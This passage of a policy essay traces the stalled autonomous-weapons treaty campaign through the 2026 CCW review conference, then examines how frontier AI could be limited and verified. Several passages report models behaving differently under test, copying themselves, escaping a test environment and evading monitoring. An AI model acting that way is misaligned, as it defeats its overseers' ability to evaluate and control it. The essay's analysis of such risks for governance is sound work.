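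Supporters also used the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2023 its disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. That resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Almost as many states voted for this much stronger resolution as for the first. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

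Reports of the campaign's support give very different totals, because they count different commitments.

| States | What they had supported |
|---|---|
| 30 CCW parties, early 2020 | The campaign's call for a ban |
| 130, August 2026 | A legally binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons |
| More than 70, including 66 CCW parties, August 2026 | Starting negotiations from the expert group's text |
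| 163, October 2026 | A resolution asking the CCW to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| 98, November 2026 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, in the middle of the review conference |

### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

In 2020, after the campaign had spent six years in the CCW with little result, Rosert and Sauer compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines and concluded that its strategy was designed for a different kind of weapon. Sauer was criticizing a campaign he supports, since he belongs to the robot arms control committee that helped found the coalition.

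| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue** | One injury that everyone can imagine | Lost limbs, mostly presented as a civilian problem | No typical injury, no agreed category and few known victims |
| **Actors** | Sweden, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, with late American support | More than 1,000 NGOs, with Canada in the lead | About 160 NGOs and 30 states, but no leading government |
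| **Institution** | CCW, by consensus | CCW, then a separate process with voting | CCW, by consensus |

The campaign had experienced lobbyists, the backing of the largest humanitarian organisations and good relations with diplomats. The only important actor it lacked was a government to lead the effort. Its other difficulties came from the issue itself and the institution where it was negotiated.

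Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than landmines because autonomy is a function that a weapon may use only part of the time. Suppose a soldier steers a drone by radio and approves each target. If the enemy jams the signal, the software may take over and choose a target itself, but an inspector would see the same drone. Nearly any weapon could have such software added, and some defensive systems have fired at incoming missiles without human approval for decades. It is therefore not obvious which weapons a ban should cover. Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatize, because stigma depends on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

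Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too heavily on the argument that autonomous weapons would kill indiscriminately. That argument worked against landmines because a mine can never recognise a child, but the software in autonomous weapons can improve. If these weapons one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than frightened young soldiers do, the argument will support using them.

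They preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity because it treats the person as an object. Better sensors would not answer this argument. They also wanted states to replace the proposed ban with a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Negotiators would then ask what the people using a weapon must know and be able to do, without first agreeing which weapons count as autonomous.

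The dignity argument has weaknesses. An artillery shell fired at a map reference doesn't recognise its victims' humanity either, and someone who would survive an attack by a more accurate machine might care more about surviving than about dignity. The duty of control also replaces some difficulties with new ones. Governments can all accept "meaningful" control and still disagree about whether an operator who approves 80 targets an hour has it. Checking compliance would probably require records of how an army used the weapon, which few armies would hand over. Even so, a duty can cover weapons nobody has thought of yet, unlike a list of banned objects.

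Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW as the landmine campaign had. They thought thirty states were too few, and previous leaders such as Canada and Norway had stayed fairly quiet. They pointed out that the CCW works by consensus out of tradition and that the convention does not strictly require it, so supporters could stay and demand a vote.

### Casualties, usefulness and stigma

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Julia Macdonald had expressed similar doubts in 2017 in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, an article for the website Lawfare. They stressed two differences between this campaign and earlier ones. Landmine campaigners could document thousands of casualties, while autonomous weapons had no comparable record of harm. And nobody yet knew how useful autonomous weapons would be. Retired officers could testify that armies had managed without mines, but no officer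 could say that about a technology still in development. A government that doesn't know how useful a weapon will be has good reason to keep its options open, especially if it expects its rivals to do so.

The first difference has shrunk. By August 2026 there were reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons, and *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) mentions them as background to the latest campaigning. But the same war has also provided the best military argument for keeping the weapons, because it has made them look more useful. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also cautions that many AI systems used in recent wars only help a human operator find targets. Campaigners who count those systems as killer robots are easy to rebut.

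Strong stigma can also backfire. The phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists, who often illustrated their stories with images from the *Terminator* films, and Rosert and Sauer argue that this let opponents dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The label also gives governments a reason to define the term so that it excludes their own weapons. In 2017, British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent, which no machine could. In 2018, China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started. These definitions allowed both governments to oppose killer robots without restricting their own weapons.

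A government may also reject the disapproval. In a 2014 article in *International Organization*, Rebecca Adler-Nissen described how states sometimes treat other countries' condemnation as a badge of honour, as Cuba did during its long dispute with the United States. It is hard to say how much this has mattered here. Russia also objected to fairly mild wording, and without the frightening name the campaign might never have been heard.

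### From a ban to human control

The campaign has changed its demand a good deal. In a 2019 paper on the elements of a future treaty, it proposed a general duty to keep meaningful human control, along with specific prohibitions. In 2021, the ICRC similarly asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. This approach would allow a ship's missile defences under certain conditions but ban a drone that targets infantry.

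Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, follows the same pattern. The campaign wants rules on human control and a ban on systems that target people. It says the expert group's text could supply the rules but does not address the ban. The ICRC also called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, but asked for additions.

The number of supporting states rose from 30 to 130 while the demand was changing, but this doesn't show that the new arguments persuaded anyone, because the 30 had supported a ban and the 130 support an instrument to "regulate", which is easier to accept. The change was probably a sensible compromise. It brought in many governments that want to keep some autonomous systems and gave the expert group something it could draft, but it did not win over the United States, Russia or Israel.

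### What governments wanted in November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for the expert group's next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. A Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany favoured negotiating an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times, 2026).

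The treaty's supporters argued that the existing laws of war assume that a human makes the decisions. A commander must judge whether a target is a soldier and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They doubted that rules written for commanders could adequately cover a machine that makes those choices, or establish who is responsible for its mistakes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Egypt had asked for a fixed deadline the month before, and Norway for a strong negotiating mandate.

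In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards quotes at length, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing law already applies to these weapons, and that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. It also argued that states could adopt voluntary rules faster than a treaty, update them as the technology changed, and avoid having separate laws for countries that ratify a treaty and countries that don't. It added that autonomy, properly used, can "reduce the risks to civilians", which is the argument Rosert and Sauer had expected the campaign to face.

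American policy had hardened since the Biden administration, though that administration did not want treaty talks either. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating with such fundamental disagreements was "likely to fail". The spokesperson wanted states first to clarify how existing law restricts the weapons, using a proposal from the United States and five allies. A treaty could still follow, but by 2026 the United States was calling one unnecessary.

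Russia announced no position before the conference. It had long held that existing law was adequate, and had earlier questioned whether the subject was ready for discussion. In a previous round it joined the United States in objecting to descriptions of human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. JURIST reported that it also wanted defence interests weighed against humanitarian ones.

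### Five days in Geneva

American and Russian diplomats had already deleted or weakened many widely supported provisions in September, when the expert group adopted its final report. Someone familiar with the talks told the *Washington Post* that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". In August, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to ensure that any changes strengthened the text.

After the dispute over the agenda, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By midweek, the campaign had counted its 98 states. Even so, the mandate weakened from draft to draft, as Løvold recorded.

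| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft finished by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main terms in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
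| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters made most of the concessions before the last two drafts. On Friday night they gave up the certainty of a binding text to try to keep the word "negotiate", but then lost that word too. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Whether or not it was, it worked, because they could not bargain with officials in Moscow.

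The supporters could have refused the final text, as 50 states did with the cluster munition protocol in 2011. The campaign had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol or specified no outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". But the governments that objected in 2011 already had a stronger treaty. In 2026 the expert group's mandate was about to expire, and a refusal would have left supporters with no talks anywhere.

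The expert group will now work through 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether its text should become a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly right, since the group was only asked to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and now has to produce an instrument. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its complaint seems stronger, because after two more years any single state can still limit the instrument to guidelines.

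### Why there is still no treaty

Many campaigners blame the forum, and the last night in Geneva supports them. In about a day and a half, a proposal with majority support became a text with no settled legal status. If the campaigners are right, the remedy is to decide by vote, either inside the CCW or somewhere else. The veto let opponents stop a CCW treaty, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to, or why more than 100 supportive governments never left for another forum.

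Rosert and Sauer blamed the design of the campaign's demand, and events since 2020 partly test that explanation. The campaign took much of their advice on human control and more states supported it, but the strongest opponents did not change their positions. A poorly designed demand may have kept support low in the early years, but it can't explain why the veto continued after the redesign. Redrafting the demand again would therefore probably win over some hesitant governments, but not Russia.

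The military value of autonomous weapons better explains the opposition to limiting them. Jamming has made radio-controlled drones unreliable in Ukraine, and a drone that can complete an attack alone keeps working after it loses the signal. Autonomous weapons also need fewer operators and react faster than people. Armies gave up very little when states banned blinding lasers by consensus. If armies now expect autonomy to decide battles, they will not all accept a serious limit on it, and campaigners must choose between a narrow rule that the major powers can accept and a stronger one that those powers do not join. Even a ban on only the systems that target people would be a serious limit, because infantry is one of the things armies most want drones to find.

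In 2020 the campaign had no leading government, but this has partly changed. Four of the seven states behind the October proposal, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions, and another member of that group, Peru, supplied the committee chair. Austria also hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024, which 144 states attended. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote that progress would take more political will and leadership, and that governments' views were more nuanced than the apparent choice for or against a treaty. These states now lead the drafting, but none has yet offered a separate conference with a date for signing, as Canada and Norway did.

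The war in Europe does not explain the deadlock over autonomous weapons well, because the deadlock began earlier. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the CCW had already discussed the weapons for nearly eight years, and its review conference two months earlier had agreed only on "possible measures". Most of the growth in state support came after the invasion. The war has certainly made the weapons more valuable and the diplomacy worse. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, because delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. But the earlier deadlock suggests that supporters would be disappointed if they waited for the war to end.

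The military value of autonomous weapons best explains why a few states object to a treaty, and the consensus rule explains why those states can block one. The other states have not negotiated a treaty without them because they lack a host for the talks.

### Routes around the veto

No government is publicly known to have proposed a parallel process in the two weeks after the conference ended on 21 November, but campaigners have been making the case for one. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that getting started mattered more than which forum they used, and that willing states should go ahead if others refused. Before the conference, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute asked states to use every mechanism "within and beyond" the CCW. Løvold concluded afterwards that governments serious about binding rules would have to look elsewhere.

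The nearest alternative is in the CCW's own text. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, now at least 65 of the 128, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Sixty-six parties had already said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, one more than the threshold, but some might hesitate to sign a proposal that openly defies Washington. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely argue that it therefore keeps its veto. Supporters could answer, as Rosert and Sauer do, that nothing in the convention rules out a vote, but they would have to win that argument first.

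The General Assembly could instead call a treaty conference, as it did for the nuclear ban. In October, 163 states voted to send the subject to the CCW. That many votes would likely be more than enough to call a conference, but many of those states, including some American allies, might not vote to move the subject out of the CCW. The disarmament committee's next regular session is in autumn 2027.

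A government could also invite willing states to its capital to negotiate a treaty, as Canada and Norway did. It would start with a usable draft, which Axworthy did not have when he issued his invitation. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join. The treaty would also be harder to monitor than the mine ban, because members could not easily tell whether an ally's drone had chosen its own target.

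The November compromise makes each of these routes harder to start, because a cautious foreign ministry can now argue that the expert group deserves a chance to use its new mandate. Unless a host appears earlier, supporters may not have a clear failure to cite until the end of 2028, sixteen years after the campaign began.

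## How frontier AI differs from the weapons that were banned

Campaigners against autonomous weapons struggled because the technology was hard to define and armies increasingly wanted it. Both problems are worse for frontier AI, because general-purpose models are not mainly weapons and businesses want them too. The table compares four technologies on features that affect whether states can agree on a treaty and enforce it.

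| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can negotiators define it?** | Yes, as a mine designed to be exploded by a person | Yes, so easily that the 2017 ban contains no definition | Partly, because autonomy is a function that software can add | Only by choosing a threshold |
| **Is the harm visible?** | Yes, in hospitals | Yes, since Hiroshima | Partly, in reports from Ukraine | Incidents are visible, but the gravest harms are still predictions |
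| **Military and economic value** | Modest military value, little economic value | Very high military value | High and rising military value | High military value and very high economic value |
| **Number of holders** | More than 50 countries once made them | Nine states | Unknown, probably dozens of armies | A handful of leading companies, mostly in two countries |
| **Ease of verification** | Fair, since inspectors can count stocks but armies can hide them | Difficult, but inspectors have decades of practice | Very difficult, because the software is invisible from outside | Possible for chips and data centres, difficult for models and research |
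| **Speed of change** | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |

The value of frontier AI and the difficulty of verifying limits on it are probably the most important differences. A government that expects a technology to decide wars or make its companies rich will limit it only if rivals do the same, and it needs some way to check that they have. Defining what to limit is also a problem, but negotiators can agree on a rough definition and correct it later. Rapid change makes both the definition and the checks go out of date.

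### Capability thresholds

Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by looking at the computer that runs it, so a treaty would have to define the models it covers by something measurable. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the degree to which AI does AI research.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, since a developer can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until the Trump administration revoked it in 2025.

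But developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. The American rule would therefore not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

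Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring what campaigners worry about, but developers now set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" some groups to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this threshold if the wording was read very literally, but judged that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. The company rewrote the threshold in May.

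A treaty could stop companies from changing where a red line is set, but governments would still have to agree on how to test whether a model has crossed it. Bello describes how researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed the red line for self-replication. Models are also increasingly able to tell tests from real use, and may behave differently in each.

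AI models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. The evaluation group METR measures models by the longest software tasks they can complete at least half the time, with length defined as how long the tasks take humans. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

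The degree to which AI automates research bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. Companies can easily report how much of their code AI writes, but that figure may mislead. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64 per cent of the original time, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast, even if AI writes nearly all the code. If AI also chose the experiments and interpreted the results, research might go much faster with little change in the share of code it wrote. A useful threshold would have to be based on the overall speed-up, which only the companies have the records to estimate.

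### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's leaders suggested another measure in November 2026. A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. For each position in a passage, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

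Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own scores and argued for using perplexity to compare developers. He wanted developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each limit only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.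 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has some advantages over the other measures. It doesn't require guessing in advance which dangerous ability to test for, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

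On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of the post, reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

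Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their scores look worse without weakening their models, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a finished model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

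OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that the record shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies.

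Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still support such a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. As an extreme example of gaming, they describe a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do appear. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to inspect training data and methods to catch subtler ones. Another worry is that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then make a sudden jump when someone lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues reply that even a temporary delay is worth having, and that a first standard could be improved.

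That is a good reason for companies to adopt a perplexity limit voluntarily, but a weaker reason to put one in a treaty, which is much harder to amend. Larsen and colleagues also think further training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent recursive self-improvement.

### The American relabelling of AI

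While companies debated how to measure superintelligence, the US government redefined the word. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. In the order's definition, quoted by Bello, the new terms "mean the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'".

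Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems that would surpass people at nearly everything. Bello argues that if the word covers every AI system, it can no longer mark the point where closer checks should begin. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the researchers' older meaning, but someone who knew only the government's definition could read it as a call to ban even spam filters.

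Treaties define their own terms, so negotiators could work around the renaming of AI fairly easily. It is a bigger nuisance for campaigners, who have to explain the word to the public before they can argue for the ban. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still found confusion over the term on 6 December. Some international bodies have avoided both "AI" and "super intelligence". In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee wrote of "advanced intelligence technologies".

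### What nuclear inspectors relied on

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can check each other's most secret activities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three main systems. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it, check the layout of plants and watch for diversion. Intelligence agencies pass on tips about secret sites. Under the strongest American-Soviet treaties, each country reported the number and location of its missiles, and the other checked these reports with satellites and visits. For nuclear tests, about 300 stations monitor for explosions and sample the air.

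Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of each system, but earlier versions did worse. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections, because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. Governments then gave inspectors more power to look elsewhere.

These systems depend on physical measurements that both sides can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No equivalent instrument exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to prove to a suspicious government that the model is safe.

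A treaty without inspections is a poor alternative. The Soviet Union joined the convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly developed such weapons (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The outside world learned of the programme from defectors.

### Checking chips and data centres

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty focus on hardware, because a large data centre is much easier to find than software. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check that their snapshots matched the record, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm the record.

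Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a secret project, inspectors who examined 300 declared chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used for the project (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling cannot find undeclared chips, so governments would also have to track advanced chips from the factory.

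Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale training could be about as difficult as the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. States already disclose where their nuclear power plants are, so they might accept the same for data centres. His rough estimates put the direct cost of inspections at or below that of nuclear safeguards. But engineers would first have to develop secure inspection methods that did not expose a company's models or customers' data. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as nuclear inspectors did.

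Baker's conclusion covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a good 2023 chip could achieve in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence agency. If better methods cut the number of operations tenfold, 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough, and many ordinary data centres use more power than that.

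Reinforcement learning is also hard for inspectors to detect, because much of it consists of having a model generate answers and then scoring them, and chips also generate answers when they serve customers. An inspector might see that the chips were busy but not be able to tell whether the company was improving a model or selling access to one. Good records would help, but only if the company let inspectors study them closely.

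Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. The release of a trained model also has no direct nuclear counterpart. Anyone who has a stolen model can easily make as many copies as they like, which isn't possible with a stolen warhead.

Even good inspections cannot force a country to comply. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish the country responsible. An AI agency with the same powers would report to the same council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Countries can also stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

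### Advantages that earlier campaigners lacked

AI campaigners have some advantages too. An agreement among a handful of companies and two governments could cover most of frontier AI, and a few countries control the supply of advanced chips.

A small number of competitors does not guarantee restraint. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. Spending on safety can also increase overall risk in this model, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. But a small group can at least meet, exchange data and notice when one member leaves.

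Several of these developers also say that their technology is dangerous. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI wants an international body able to slow AI development, and that a few days earlier Anthropic had called for the option to pause. OpenAI says that in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, it temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

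Campaigners can quote these statements to any official who thinks the danger is science fiction. The statements are less useful for deciding what the rules should be, because the companies want to keep building and know far more than regulators about which limits would hurt them. OpenAI and Anthropic published their scores voluntarily, but outsiders cannot check either set.

It may also help that AI technology is still changing. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them, and no army yet depends on superintelligence. Companies also replace their AI chips every few years, so if manufacturers built verification features into the next generation, chips with those features could soon provide most of the world's AI computing power. Redesigning landmines, by contrast, does nothing about the mines already in the ground, and one laid in the 1970s can still explode today.

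### Treaty time and AI time

The usual objection to a treaty is that it would take too long. These are the times from the launch of each coalition to an agreed text, and then to a treaty in force:

- Landmines: the campaign began in October 1992. States adopted the text in September 1997, after 59 months, and it took effect in March 1999, after 77.
- Cluster munitions: the coalition began in November 2003. The text followed in May 2008, after 54 months, and took effect in August 2010, after 81.
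- International Criminal Court: the coalition began in February 1995. The text followed in July 1998, after 41 months, and took effect in July 2002, after 89.
- Nuclear ban: the campaign began in April 2007. The text followed in July 2017, after 123 months, and took effect in January 2021, after 165.

If the AI campaign began with the red-lines call of September 2025 and moved at the pace of the criminal court campaign, the fastest of the four to get a treaty adopted, governments would adopt an AI treaty in February 2029. At the pace of the landmine campaign, whose treaty was the fastest to take effect, an AI treaty would be in force in February 2032. At the pace of the nuclear ban campaign, governments would adopt the treaty in December 2035, and it would take effect in June 2039.

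The companies forecast much shorter timelines. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). OpenAI expects AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress "within the next few years". These forecasts may be too optimistic, since companies have reasons to impress investors, but recent progress makes them hard to dismiss. According to 机器之心, a model that Anthropic was using internally in November scored well above the strongest one it had released.

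A 41-month campaign ending in December 2026 would have begun in July 2023, when GPT-4 was four months old. A 59-month campaign would have begun in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A treaty that took that long would probably apply to systems very different from those its campaigners first had in mind.

The comparison somewhat overstates how long treaties take to negotiate, because most of that time went into building support. The final text of the landmine treaty came only 11 months after the first Ottawa conference, and the treaty entered into force 18 months later. If a government opened similar talks on AI in January 2027, states could have a text by December and a treaty in force by mid-2029. A treaty would still come too late if the forecasts for 2027 are right, but not if progress is a few years slower.

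States that hold a weapon can also reach agreement much faster when they want to. After years of argument over nuclear tests, the final talks in Moscow in July 1963 lasted under two weeks, and the partial ban took effect that October. The small number of AI developers makes a similarly quick agreement possible, though it would depend far more on the US and Chinese governments than on a coalition of NGOs.

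A treaty can also let members change its limits later. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds all of them, without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could update its thresholds the same way. But a cautious government might hesitate to join a treaty if other countries could change its most important threshold.

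### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to recommend policies for AI. Critics think the two technologies are too different for that history to be a useful guide. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses across the economy. Governments built the bomb, but private companies lead in AI. AI software is hard to detect, the field changes quickly, and experts disagree about the danger of AI in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

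Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, which researchers can adapt to rivalry over AI, and it shows which policies failed and why. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since American officials seriously proposed in 1946 that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile powers agreeing on rules they could verify.

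This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, because a nuclear policy that suits AI counts as a model to copy and one that doesn't counts as a warning. The survey also covers only works that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history, so it cannot show whether the history of aviation, medicine or finance would have been a better guide.

Nuclear history is the best source on how rival powers verify an agreement, but the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions are better sources on how a coalition of NGOs can persuade dozens of smaller governments to act. Neither involved a technology like frontier AI, which private companies sell to the public and improve every few months.

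The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan does seem relevant to AI. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that the superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. A worldwide limit on perplexity would create the opposite problem, because companies at the limit would have to stop while those behind caught up. China might therefore find the limit attractive, while the United States would have the most to lose.
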